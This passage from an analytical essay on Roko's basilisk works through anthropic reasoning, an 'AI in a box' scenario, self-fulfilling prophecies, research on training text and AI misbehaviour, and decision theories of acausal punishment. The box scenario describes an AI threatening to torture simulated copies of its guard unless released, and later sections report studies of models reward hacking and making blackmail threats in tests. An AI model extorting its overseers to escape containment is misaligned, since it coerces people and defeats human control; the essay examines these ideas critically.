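Two other difficulties that Weatherson raises seem less serious. In the first, a thousand cells run through all the colours so gradually that no one could tell any cell from the next. If neighbouring cells deserve equal credence, then so do all of them, and a woman who can see green walls would have to think it just as likely that she was in a red cell. To fix this, Weatherson suggests counting two situations as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same situations. He also notes that some philosophers count everything a person knows as part of her evidence. On that view, Dr. Evil and Dup may have different evidence even though they can't tell, and the principle would be false. Weatherson doesn't press this, because Elga would reject the view. According to Azhar and colleagues,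 the philosopher Bradley has defended the principle against Weatherson at length.

### An AI in a box

A well-known variant replaces the PDF with an artificial intelligence. The AI runs on an isolated computer and can only exchange text with the person guarding it. It tells her that unless she lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of her and torture each for a thousand subjective years. When this doesn't persuade her, it adds that the copies will start in exactly the situation she was in five minutes ago and live through the same conversation, and asks how sure she is that she isn't one of them.

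In online discussion of the case, many people answer that the AI couldn't do this, since it would need detailed information about the guard's brain and has only seen her typing. This is a good reason to doubt that it could copy her accurately. It gives her less reassurance that she is the real guard, because an inaccurate copy with invented memories would have nothing to check them against.

She also can't rule out being a copy on the grounds that the AI has only threatened to make copies if she refuses, and she hasn't refused yet. A copy in the middle of the same conversation would reason the same way and be wrong. And the AI could have made the copies before it spoke, which would make its threat closer to the PDF's.

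Some people suggest that the guard could test whether she is simulated by challenging the AI to cause her pain immediately, which it could do to a simulated person but not to a real one on the other side of a screen. If she feels nothing, that is some evidence that she is real. It isn't conclusive, because an AI that wanted its copies to behave like the original guard would have to keep their experiences the same as hers, so it wouldn't hurt them either.

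Only the real guard can open the box, so a copy's answer affects only what happens to the copy. Similarly, Dup's surrender wouldn't stop any real bomb. The threat depends on the real guard choosing to protect herself in case she is a copy. A guard who cared more about what the AI might do to the rest of the world could refuse even if she thought she was probably simulated. Others propose always switching off an AI that makes such threats, so that it would gain nothing by making them. This raises the separate question of whether the AI would have any reason to create the copies.

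One reply is that anyone can make a similar threat by saying that he is imagining your life in detail and will imagine you in pain unless you give him £100. He may be telling the truth about what he imagines, but people easily ignore him because they don't believe that his imagining creates a conscious person. The guard likewise has to judge whether the AI's simulations are conscious before she counts any copies.

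Suppose she concludes there is a 0.001 chance that the AI has made a million copies of her. By Elga's principle, her credence that she is one of them should be just under 0.001. The AI's question seems much more alarming because it leads her to compare one original with a million copies before she has decided whether the copies exist. But some people think the number of copies should also affect whether she believes they exist.

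### Two ways of counting observers

There are two well-known rules for using the fact of one's own existence as evidence.

- The self-sampling assumption is that a person should reason as if she had been picked at random from all the people who actually exist, in the past, present or future, within some reference class. A reference class is the group she treats herself as a random member of, such as all humans.
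- The self-indication assumption is that she should also favour worlds that contain more observers like her, in proportion to how many there are.

Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he wakes one person in a sealed room. If it lands tails, he wakes 100 people in 100 identical rooms. Assume that no one else exists except the experimenter, whom we leave out of the reference class. A woman wakes in one of the rooms. Under self-sampling, she was certain to find herself in such a room either way, so her credence in tails stays at 1/2. Under self-indication, her credence in tails should be 100/101, because 100 times as many people are in her position if the coin landed tails.

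Each rule has an awkward consequence. Self-indication seems to let people settle scientific questions without experiments. If two theories of the universe were equally well supported, but one implied a trillion times as many observers like us, a follower of this rule would be almost certain of that theory. Self-sampling avoids this when everyone in both universes belongs to the reference class and has the same evidence, but its answers depend on the choice of reference class, which the rule doesn't specify.

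In the guard's case, self-indication multiplies the odds that the copies exist by about a million. Her odds go from 1 to 999 to about 1,000 to 1, and she should be 99.9% confident that she is a copy. Under self-sampling among people in exactly her position, her credence that she is a copy stays just below 0.001. A follower of self-indication is therefore an easy target for anyone who claims enough copies, unless her prior credence in such claims falls as fast as the number of copies grows.

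### Copying only those who have heard

Under the same two rules, hearing of a threat can be evidence that it is real. This example keeps the invented figures from the target-rule model, in which P(H) is 0.001 and 10,000 people in a million are aware of the threat whether or not H is true. H now also includes the claim that the threat-maker will make 99 indistinguishable copies of each aware person and no copies of anyone else.

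Without a threat-maker, the aware are 1% of the population. With one, there are a million aware people, counting originals and copies, alongside 990,000 unaware ones. Someone who reasons by self-sampling over all people, copies included, should then calculate

P(A given H) = 1,000,000 / 1,990,000 ≈ 0.503

P(A given not-H) = 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01

The likelihood ratio is about 50, so the odds on H rise from 1:999 to about 50:999, a credence of about 4.8%. The whole increase comes from the copying, which makes aware people much more common in a world with a threat-maker. No common cause links her hearing of the threat to the threat-maker in this example.

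The result disappears if her reference class includes only people who are aware of the threat, because P(A) is then 1 with or without a threat-maker and her credence stays at 0.001. It also disappears if the threat-maker copies everyone 99 times, since 1% of the enlarged population would still be aware.

Self-indication gives a total ratio of 100 to 1 in favour of H in both cases, because H multiplies the number of people in her position by 100. The cases differ in how much of that ratio comes from her being aware of the threat. If the threat-maker copies everyone, her existence alone favours H by 100 to 1, and hearing of the threat adds nothing. If it copies only the aware, the total population is 1.99 times as large under H, so her existence favours H by 1.99 to 1. Being aware then contributes a further factor of about 50.25, which brings the total to 100.

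| Rule | Whom the threat-maker copies | Ratio from existing | Ratio from being aware | Final credence in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, all people | Only the aware | 1 | 50.25 | 4.8% |
| Self-sampling, all people | Everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Self-sampling, the aware | Either | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Self-indication | Only the aware | 1.99 | 50.25 | 9.1% |
| Self-indication | Everyone | 100 | 1 | 9.1% |

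Counting people across a thousand possible worlds, as in the earlier examples, now gives the self-indication answer. If the threat-maker copies only the aware, the one world with a threat-maker contains a million aware people and the other 999 contain 9,990,000 between them, so about 9.1% of aware people live in the threat-maker's world. Earlier, every world had the same population, so counting people across all the worlds gave the same answer as picking a world first and then a person in it. If the thousand worlds really existed side by side, a person who reasoned as if randomly chosen from everyone in all of them would also arrive at 9.1%.

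These credences also affect the risk of harm. Suppose the threat-maker harms one copy in ten and no originals. If H is true, 99 in 100 aware people are copies. With the 4.8% credence, an aware person's risk is about 0.048 × 0.99 × 0.1, or roughly 1 in 210. If she instead treats herself as a random member of the aware group alone, her risk is about 1 in 10,000. The threat-maker is the same in both cases, and the figures differ only because she compares herself to a different group.

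The two rules also respond differently to larger threats. If the threat-maker made a million versions of each aware person instead of 100, self-indication would multiply the odds by a million and put her credence in H at 99.9%. Under self-sampling over all people, the ratio could never exceed 100, because one person in a hundred is aware in the world without a threat-maker, and at most everyone is aware in the world with one. This limit rises as awareness becomes rarer. If only one person in a million had heard of the threat in the world without a threat-maker, the limit would be a million.

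The example overstates the effect by assigning the whole 0.001 to threat-makers that copy people in this particular way. Most ways an AI might punish people involve no copies. Suppose that only 1% of the credence in H, or 0.00001, belongs to threat-makers that make 99 copies of each aware person and copy no one else. Self-sampling over all people would then raise the total credence in H from 0.001 to only about 0.0015. A hearer should also reserve some credence for threat-makers that copy only people who have not heard of the threat, which would lower her credence in H.

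### People who think about AI

According to a similar argument, people who work on AI should suspect that they are living in a simulation. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, an online essay, presents a thought experiment in which the reader is a soul that will wake up as a random one of the 100 billion or more humans who have ever lived. At some point, these humans will create a superintelligent AI that colonises the universe. The soul wakes up as one of the first thousand people trying to influence that event, which seems very unlikely to happen by chance.

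Finding oneself to be a person who influences what an AI will be like would be less surprising in a simulation. The essay suggests that an AI might simulate the various ways other AIs could have come about, to learn which ones exist in the universe. To save effort, it would run the most influential moments most often, including the thoughts of people who affected what the AI would be like. A large share of simulated experience might then belong to such people.

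Invented figures can illustrate the argument. Suppose that a thousand people out of 100 billion, or 1 in 100 million, are among those early influences. One of them starts with a credence of 1 in a million that she is in a simulation of this kind, and thinks that half of the people in such simulations are early influences. The likelihood ratio is then 50 million, and her credence rises to 98%. But if the simulations reproduce all of human history in the usual proportions, the ratio is 1 and her credence stays at 1 in a million. The result depends almost entirely on the guess about whom an AI would simulate, and *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* acknowledges that this part of the argument is shaky.

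One commenter on the essay objects that everybody is special in some respect, and asks how probable it is that his name is Alex, given that his name is Alex. The writer replies that a soul looking down on the world wouldn't notice Alex's name, but would notice the people about to influence the most important event in history. The reply has some force, because the writer has given a reason for simulators to care about AI, and nobody has given one for them to care about the name Alex. But that reason has to be independent of the reader's own interests.

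Suppose there are 1,000 hobbies, and one person in 1,000 has each of them. A woman who collects barometers notices that her hobby is rare and wonders whether she is in a simulation of barometer collectors. If simulators would pick one hobby at random and simulate only people who had it, the probability that they picked barometers is 1 in 1,000. An unsimulated person has the same probability of collecting them, so her hobby is not evidence for or against her being simulated. It would favor simulation by a factor of 1,000 only if she assumed that simulators would pick barometers, and her own interest in barometers does not justify that assumption.

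The same commenter points out that people in many fields believe they are about to influence the most important event in history. Suppose one person in fifty has a belief like this, and someone who works on AI can't tell whether hers is better founded than theirs. Her evidence is then that she has the kind of belief found in 2% of people, rather than that she is one of a thousand people in 100 billion. If half of the people in the simulations have such a belief, the likelihood ratio is 25, and her credence that she is in a simulation rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 40,000. Someone who has only read a magazine article about the basilisk has even less reason to think she is unusual, because far more than a thousand people have read one.

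The result also depends on what one counts. The essay proposes counting moments of experience instead of people, because even AI researchers spend most of their time thinking about something else. This makes thinking about AI even rarer, which strengthens the argument. One could also count animals. If the reference class in the copying example included so many uncopied fish and birds that only one observer in a million had heard of the threat, the ratio under self-sampling would rise from about 50 to almost 100. Depending on the class, the same 99 copies can support any ratio from 1 to nearly 100.

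### Copies that are not quite the same

Elga's principle applies only to people who can't tell their situations apart, but simulations of a past person would rarely get every detail right. Suppose a man learns that a future AI will make 99 copies of him from old records. The records don't show the crack in his bedroom ceiling, so each copy will see a crack in a different place. He sees the crack above the window and concludes that he must be the original, since no copy will see one there.

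This reasoning is hard to fault if he takes for granted that the original's crack is above the window, because there is then only one person he could be, given what he believes about the world. Still, it seems too easy. Each copy will look at its own ceiling and argue in the same way, and it would be odd if the position of a crack could settle whether someone is simulated.

But he had no independent way of knowing that. He knows only that somebody sees a crack above the window. Before he looked, he had no reason to expect that crack to belong to the original rather than to any particular copy. It could appear in any of 100 places in the story, so if the story is otherwise right, he should be about 99% confident that he is a copy. He is now uncertain about which of 100 slightly different worlds is real, instead of about where he is in a single world.

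This version of the argument is more flexible because the copies no longer have to be exactly alike. But he has to judge which worlds are similar enough to be equally likely before he looks, and Bertrand's paradox makes such judgements hard to defend in general. The judgement seems fair if the worlds differ only in whether the ceiling has a crack. It would be much less clear if the supposed copies were of another species or could always see a label reading "simulation", since he would then need a reason to think he had been misled about far more than a crack.

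The issue affects Bostrom's wider argument, made in 2003, that we may very well be living in a computer simulation. Azhar and colleagues mention that the philosopher Birch, in a paper that rejects this argument, considered whether Elga's principle could support its assumptions. Simulated people in general would have lives that differ from ours in many ways, so such an argument needs either a reference class broad enough to include them or a judgement about which worlds are equally likely.

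Seeing large numbers of simulated people being created need not make us more confident that we are simulated ourselves. Suppose a woman thinks it is 50% likely that simulating people is feasible. If it is, her credence that she is simulated is 0.9, so her overall credence is 0.45. She then learns that her own civilisation is running millions of such simulations. Suppose an unsimulated civilisation would reach this stage with probability 0.2, but a simulated one would do so with probability only 0.01, because simulations inside simulations use too much computing power. Her credence that she is simulated then falls to about 0.31.

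| Possibility | Credence before | Probability of seeing simulations | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible, and she is simulated | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Feasible, and she is not simulated | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Not feasible | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

She is now certain that people can be simulated, but her credence that she is simulated has fallen from 0.45 to 0.31. If simulated civilisations reached the same stage as often as unsimulated ones, her credence would have risen to 0.9.

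## How spreading an idea can cause the thing it describes

People who hear about a dangerous machine may build it or pay for it, and others may try to stop it. In this ordinary causal sense, spreading the idea can affect whether the threat-maker exists. In the arguments about copies, hearing of a threat could change only what a person should believe.

### Evidence and effect in one example

Suppose a magazine is considering an article about the basilisk that would reach a million people. Let M be the event that the article appears. As in the earlier common-cause model, interest in the technology is equally likely to be high or low, and the editor is more likely to run the article when interest is high. If the article appears, a few readers help to build the machine, which adds 0.0001 to the probability of H whether interest is high or low. All the numbers are invented.

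| Interest in the technology | Probability | Probability of M | P(H) without the article | P(H) with the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 |
| Low | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |

A reader who comes across the article, and doesn't know how much interest there is, should raise her credence that interest is high from 0.5 to 0.7. Her credence in H is then

P(H given M) = 0.7 × 0.0016 + 0.3 × 0.0006 = 0.0013

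If the editor had tossed a coin to decide, the article would be no evidence about interest, and high interest would keep its probability of 0.5:

P(H given do(M)) = 0.5 × 0.0016 + 0.5 × 0.0006 = 0.0011

The two sums use the same probabilities of H and differ only in how they weight them. If the coin had kept the article out, the probability of H would have been 0.0010, so the effect of publishing is 0.0001. The probability of H is 0.0013 in worlds where the editor chose to run the article and 0.0008 in worlds where he chose not to. Treating that whole difference as the article's effect would give an estimate five times too high.

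*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes a similar test, using the example of a teacher who believes that a student is gifted and a student who does well. If the belief helped to cause the result, the student would have done worse had the teacher thought her mediocre. If the belief only reflected her ability, she would have done just as well. Researchers have tried this by picking pupils at random and telling teachers that these pupils had unusual potential. The effect was real but modest. Under the most favourable conditions, 63% of those pupils scored above the comparison group's median on an IQ test, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

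### A run on a bank

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) introduced the term for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. Its main example is a fictional bank, the Last National, which is sound until a rumour spreads in 1932 that it can't pay its depositors. They hurry to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

For example, a hypothetical bank owes £1,000 to each of 1,000 depositors. It has £200,000 in cash and has lent out £900,000, which borrowers will repay over several years, so it has £100,000 more than it owes. But if it needs money immediately, it can only sell the loans to investors for 70p in the pound.

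| Depositors who have withdrawn | Cash left | Loans left | Still owed to depositors | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £200,000 | £900,000 | £1,000,000 | +£100,000 |
| 200 | £0 | £900,000 | £800,000 | +£100,000 |
| 400 | £0 | £614,000 | £600,000 | +£14,000 |
| 500 | £0 | £471,000 | £500,000 | −£29,000 |
| 830 | £0 | £0 | £170,000 | −£170,000 |

The first 200 withdrawals only use up the cash. After that, the bank has to sell about £1,430 of loans to pay each depositor £1,000. The 434th withdrawal leaves it owing more than its remaining loans are worth, which makes the rumour true. If the run continues, the last 170 depositors get nothing.

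Everyone in the queue may be acting sensibly. Biggs points out that a depositor loses little by withdrawing needlessly but can lose everything by staying in a failing bank. Even a depositor who knows the rumour is false has reason to withdraw if she expects enough others to believe it.

Merton contrasts the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't depend on what astronomers predict. He also warns that whoever started the rumour will cite the bank's failure as proof that the rumour was true all along. Likewise, if frightened readers of the basilisk story built the machine, its existence would not show that the story had been well founded when they read it.

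Real bank runs only partly support this mechanism. Biggs reviews evidence that runs in the United States in 1893 forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but he finds little evidence that runs often caused solvent banks to fail. Studies of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, found that the banks that failed were already in worse condition than those that survived. Large depositors knew more about a bank's finances and tended to stay with sound banks.

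Fear also leads to the outcome much less directly for the basilisk than for a bank run. Any depositor can help drain a bank by withdrawing money. A reader who fears the basilisk would have to decide that helping to build it was safer than refusing, and then have skills or money that made a difference. She would have little reason to help unless she expected other people to build it anyway. Biggs describes similar reasoning among Marxists who believed that revolution was inevitable and concluded that they should foment it.

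### Predictions that prevent themselves

In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because it changes people's behaviour. For example, an engineer might warn that a dam will burst in the spring, and the owners might believe him and prevent the collapse by lowering the water and repairing the wall.

The basilisk story could work in the same way. A designer who took Roko's warning seriously might make sure her system could never punish anyone for past inaction. In the magazine example, the article's effect of 0.0001 might combine 0.0003 from readers who help and −0.0002 from readers who take precautions. If the precautions contributed −0.0004 instead, the net effect would be −0.0001, and P(H given do(M)) would be 0.0009, below the 0.0010 for a world without the article.

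Seeing the article could still give a reader reason to worry more. With a net effect of −0.0001, the probability of H after publication is 0.0014 when interest is high and 0.0004 when it is low, so P(H given M) is 0.7 × 0.0014 + 0.3 × 0.0004 = 0.0011. Her credence in H should have been 0.00095 before she knew whether the article would appear. The article makes the threat-maker less probable, but her credence rises because she has learned that interest is probably high. Similarly, seeing fire engines in her street should make her more confident that there is a fire there, even though fire engines put fires out.

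### Hyperstition

Some writers call the basilisk a "hyperstition", a word the philosopher Nick Land coined in 1995 by combining "hyper" with "superstition". He regarded superstitions as merely false beliefs, but used "hyperstition" for ideas that help to make themselves real. People have also applied the word to the price of Bitcoin, which depends heavily on what buyers believe other buyers will pay.

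Hyperstition covers some cases that Merton's term does not. A self-fulfilling prophecy starts with a false belief, and Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand how it came true. A hyperstition can start as a story that nobody believes. For example, an engineer might build a device because she enjoyed reading about it in a novel. People can also spread a hyperstition deliberately in the hope of making it real.

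Land also described hyperstition as working like a time-travelling device, which suggests that the future helps cause itself. The engineer's case can be explained without backward causation, because the novel came first. The term "hyperstition" adds no information about the probability of H beyond P(H given do(M)). Anyone who calls the basilisk a hyperstition is assuming that the story is helping to produce the AI, and would need separate evidence of that.

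### One hearer among a million

The article in the original example reaches a million people and raises the probability of H from 0.0010 to 0.0011. The average effect per hearer is

0.0001 / 1,000,000 = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. If an experimenter told one more ordinary person about the basilisk, P(H given do(A)) would be higher than it would otherwise have been by roughly this amount. In the earlier common-cause model, hearing of the threat was evidence that raised a person's credence in H by 0.0002, which is two million times as much.

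The effect is also small compared with the risk of becoming a target. Suppose the threat-maker harms only people who have heard of it, each with probability 0.1. Once a million people have heard, the probability that it exists is 0.0011, so making one more person a target adds 0.0011 × 0.1, or about 0.0001, to her risk of harm. Telling her also makes the threat-maker slightly more likely to exist, but this adds only about 0.00000000001 to her risk. It also endangers the million people who already know, 100,000 of whom the threat-maker would harm if it existed, but this adds only 0.00001 expected victims, about a tenth of the new hearer's own added risk.

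Writers can make a similar calculation about a single story. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios, replies to critics who think that stories about dangerous AI could make future systems dangerous. The group calls its writing "a drop in the ocean" of the text that shapes such systems. It concedes that an unusually accurate story might matter more, because an AI might identify itself as the AI described.

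An average can mislead a reader who knows that she isn't average. Suppose that ten of the million readers run AI companies or fund them, and that these ten account for 90% of the article's effect. Each of the ten then raises the probability of H by 0.000009, and each of the others by about one in a hundred billion. The average, one in ten billion, is ten times too high for nearly everyone and 90,000 times too low for the ten. In *examples of self fulfilling prophecies in ai alignment*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor suggests that a single blog, Slate Star Codex, significantly influenced several of the leading AI companies. The evidence is anecdotal, but if the suggestion is right, a few readers can have more effect than all the others combined.

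The average also does not distinguish hearing a story from passing it on. The magazine's editor is one person, but his decision accounts for the whole 0.0001. Some readers may make H less probable, so the average does not show whether a particular reader raises or lowers the probability.

Thresholds are less of a problem. In the bank run, a single withdrawal makes the bank insolvent, and most of the others don't affect whether that happens. A depositor who can't tell how close the bank is to that point can still use the average effect of a withdrawal to estimate the expected effect of her own.

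### Effects of the basilisk story on people

The LessWrong ban is often cited as an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it. Other websites began to discuss the basilisk, and for several years RationalWiki was the main source on the affair. The webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it in 2014, the year of Auerbach's article in *Slate*. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video, and in 2018 Elon Musk contacted her after thinking of the same pun. A 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror* refers to the basilisk.

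The ban probably contributed to this fame, since many accounts present the basilisk as forbidden knowledge. But how much it contributed is hard to estimate, because a story frightening enough to provoke a ban might have spread widely without one. The publicity certainly made more people aware of the idea, including at least one with great influence over AI, but Musk's joke is not evidence that it has changed what anyone builds.

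The evidence of distress is mainly second-hand reports, such as Roko's remark about a colleague's nightmares and RationalWiki's account of frightened readers. The story has probably upset some people, but we can't tell from these reports what share of hearers it upsets. Gwern, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, wrote that only a few users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. The ban may have kept others from speaking up, and people who weren't bothered had little reason to write to anyone about it.

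The most serious case concerns Ziz LaSota, a blogger who was once part of the rationalist movement around LessWrong. *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* (Beam, 2025), a *New York Times* article, describes her preoccupation with the basilisk. LaSota had written on her blog that she came to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world. This nearly reverses the usual version, in which the AI punishes people who don't help. When the article appeared, LaSota and her followers were in jail and six people were dead. *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders* (Al-Sibai) mentions her followers' alleged killing of a Border Patrol agent.

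This does not show that hearing about the basilisk makes people violent. Many people have heard the story, and LaSota held other unusual beliefs that could have mattered more. Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, blamed a wider habit of thinking that AI will either bring utopia or kill everyone, which she thought went part of the way towards creating the dynamics of a doomsday cult. Al-Sibai quotes Yudkowsky as saying that some of the movement's "weird people" had turned out to be "genuinely crazy", in a way that was contagious among the susceptible. If he is right, people who were already vulnerable may have been more likely to fixate on the basilisk. Serious harm would then be much more likely given such a fixation than if an experimenter told the story to someone chosen at random.

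None of these harms is D, the event that the threat-maker carries out the threat. A person who lies awake worrying about the basilisk suffers because of her belief, and would suffer just as much if no such AI ever existed. The closest parallel in Merton is the student who spends so much time worrying about failing an exam that he fails it, but worrying about the basilisk can't make an AI punish anyone.

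The two kinds of harm also differ in whether they depend on P(H). Suppose that one hearer in 10,000 becomes seriously distressed, so that an article reaching a million people distresses 100. If P(H) is 0.0011 and the threat-maker would harm a tenth of those who are aware, the expected number of people it will harm is 110. If a better estimate put P(H) at one in a million, that number would fall to 0.1, but the article would still distress 100 people. A moderator can therefore have a good reason to remove a post even when almost certain that the threat is imaginary.

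### Stories in the training data of AI

A story about a dangerous AI might also affect future systems without persuading any human. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then give it further training, called post-training, to make it a useful assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a fairly small model that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. Each version answered 4,174 questions that offered a choice between behaving well and misbehaving. On questions about scenarios that also appeared in the added documents, the ordinary version chose misbehaviour 45% of the time. Adding enough documents about misbehaving AI to make up about 1% of the training text raised this to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On questions without matching documents, the ordinary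 version and the one trained on misbehaving AI both chose misbehaviour 40% of the time. After post-training, the version with the misbehaviour documents chose misbehaviour less often than the ordinary one, although adding such documents only late in training caused a lasting increase. The researchers trained each version only once, and a choice between two written answers is a crude measure of what a system would do.

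Other experiments suggest that later training can matter more. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that documents describing how Anthropic's model Claude cheats on tasks could make it cheat more, but AI Futures Project notes that simple post-training removed most of this effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents from Tice and colleagues' experiment. The documents affected its answers to similar questions, but after post-training in reasoning they made no significant overall difference to how the model carried out tasks. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used documents about fictional trading rules instead of misbehaving AI. The model chose the option required by the rules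 90% of the time, but only 13% when 2% of the later training examples favoured profit instead. Anthropic gives stories a larger role. Euronews (2026) quotes its belief that internet text portraying AI as evil was the original source of Claude's blackmail threats in tests. All this research concerns what a model learns from its training text, not what a person learns about H or does after hearing about the basilisk.

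## Whether a future agent would have a reason to punish those who knew

The fourth reading is that someone's learning of a threat gives a future agent a reason to carry it out. This reading concerns how such an agent would behave once it existed, whereas the previous section covered whether anyone would build one.

### What the argument assumes

LessWrong's account of Roko's reasoning uses two agents. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that will run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows this before anyone runs him because she has a copy of his source code. If she is certain that someone will eventually run him, she seems to have a good reason to leave the money, even though Bob has never contacted her.

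For the basilisk to be in Bob's position, four things must be true:

- It will exist.
- It can find out who knew about it and who helped.
- Its policy on punishment influences people before it exists. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation, as distinct from a single act.
- This influence is worth more to it than punishing people costs.

The argument is hard to sustain if the agent is certain to exist. Alice gives in because she is sure Bob will exist, but an AI that would exist whatever people did would gain nothing by frightening them into building it. Bob avoids this problem because he wants money. Roko's AI partly avoids it because it wants to exist sooner, and donations might speed up its creation.

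Finding out who helped is a practical problem. The AI might have to work out, decades later, who had read a magazine article and what they did afterwards. Mistakes would weaken the threat. If it punished 80% of those who refused but also 20% of those who helped, helping would lower a person's risk by only 60 percentage points.

The claims about influence and cost are harder to assess because they depend on how an agent should choose when other people have already acted on their predictions of its choice.

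### Newcomb's problem

The standard puzzle about such choices is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that contains $1,000 and an opaque one that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take that box alone, and has left it empty if it expected her to take both.

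People have disagreed for over fifty years about whether to take only the opaque box or both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the opaque box receive $990,000 on average, and players who take both receive $11,000. But the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and in either case the player would get $1,000 more by taking both.

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, calculates how good the predictor has to be. In his version, the predictor estimates the probability that the player will take one box, then puts in the million with that probability. It knows everything the player knows, and perhaps more. Let p be the player's own credence that she will take one box, and let v be the variance of the predictor's estimate, which measures how far she expects that estimate to differ from p. Then

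P(million given one box) = p + v / p

P(million given both boxes) = p − v / (1 − p)

The difference between these is v / [p(1 − p)]. Taking one box has the higher expected reward if this difference is more than 0.001, which is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000.

If the predictor knows no more than the player does, its estimate is always p, so v is zero and she should take both boxes. But a predictor that knows only slightly more can make taking one box the better choice. Suppose p is 0.5 and the predictor's estimate is equally likely to be 0.52 or 0.48. The variance is then 0.0004 and the difference 0.0016, so she can expect $500,800 from taking one box and $500,200 from taking both.

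In the basilisk argument, the AI is the player and the people who imagine it are the predictor. Punishing people is like leaving the $1,000 behind, because the AI gives up something it could have kept. Being created is like receiving the million, because people create the AI only if they expect it to punish. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor usually has extraordinary insight into the player, but here ordinary people would have to predict a superintelligence. The AI also knows that it exists when it decides whether to punish, which is like seeing the million in the opaque box before choosing.

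### Four decision theories

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges each act by what the act would cause. A causal AI would not punish people for having failed to build it, because it would already exist and punishment would only use up resources. If Alice read in Bob's code that he reasoned this way, she would know that she could safely ignore him. A causal AI might still punish people to make its later threats more believable, as a human blackmailer might. But it would then be trying to influence people who were still making decisions, and nothing in the past would depend on the punishment.

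Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges each act by what she would expect if she learned that she had done it. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential player takes only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is inside. An AI that knows it exists can't get further evidence of its existence by punishing anyone, so this reasoning doesn't help the basilisk argument, although it seems to.

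Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory treats a choice as the output of a calculation that may also be running elsewhere, such as in a copy of the agent. LessWrong illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two causal agents, which consider only what their own choices cause, will both defect and get $1 each. But if the players are exact copies, they will make the same choice, so a timeless agent sees $10 and $1 as the only possible payoffs and cooperates.

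Under updateless decision theory, developed by the cryptographer Wei Dai, the agent also chooses a whole policy before taking its own observations into account, then follows it whatever it observes. An updateless AI could therefore follow the policy that would have been best before anyone knew whether it would be created, even though it now knows that it was. The basilisk argument needs an agent that reasons roughly this way.

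### When a punishing policy would pay

Let q1 be the chance that the AI is created if it really would punish, and q0 the chance if it would not. V is what it gains by being created, and K is the cost of punishing. From the updateless standpoint, a punishing policy is worth q1 × V − K and a merciful one is worth q0 × V, so punishing pays if

(q1 − q0) × V > K

This formula counts the AI's full loss, K, even if nobody builds the AI. If the AI incurs that loss only once it exists, its expected loss is q1 × K, and the condition is easier to meet. Dividing both sides by V gives a condition like Hoang's, with K / V in place of $1,000 / $1,000,000.

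Suppose, for illustration, that V is 1,000,000 and K is 10. A difference of 0.0001 between q1 and q0 would be worth 100 to the AI, ten times what it loses by punishing. So the argument doesn't fail merely because the AI loses something by punishing. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023) answers common questions from LessWrong readers who fear this kind of threat, which they call "acausal" because the threat-maker has no causal influence on its victims. One commenter there asks why torture would need to do more than make people slightly more likely to cooperate.

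The values q1 and q0 are the chances of creation under two policies the AI might really have, and people's fear may be the same under both, in which case that fear gives the AI no reason to punish. Suppose a woman pays her rent early because she once saw a film about a cruel landlord. She would pay early whether her own landlord was strict or easygoing, so he gains nothing from her by being strict. If she had instead asked his previous tenants and decided when to pay based on what they said, a reputation for strictness might have brought him the money sooner.

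The next table applies this to the AI. The assumed chance of the AI being created rises in proportion to the number of people who expect punishment, from 0.0010 if nobody does to 0.0011 if everybody does.

| How people form their expectations | Share expecting punishment if the AI would punish | Share expecting punishment if it would not | q1 − q0 | Gain from punishing, before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
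| They can read its policy | 100% | 0% | 0.0001 | 100 |
| They do slightly better than guessing | 52% | 48% | 0.000004 | 4 |
| They respond only to a story | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| They do slightly worse than guessing | 48% | 52% | −0.000004 | −4 |

People who respond only to a story may be terrified, and their fear may even help bring the AI into existence, but it gives the AI no reason to punish anyone. If people predict the AI's real policy slightly better than by guessing, the gain of 4 from punishing is less than the full loss of 10, but more than the expected loss of about 0.01 if the AI loses anything only once it exists. With stakes like these, even a very weak connection between people's expectations and the AI's real policy could matter, so the important question is whether there is any connection.

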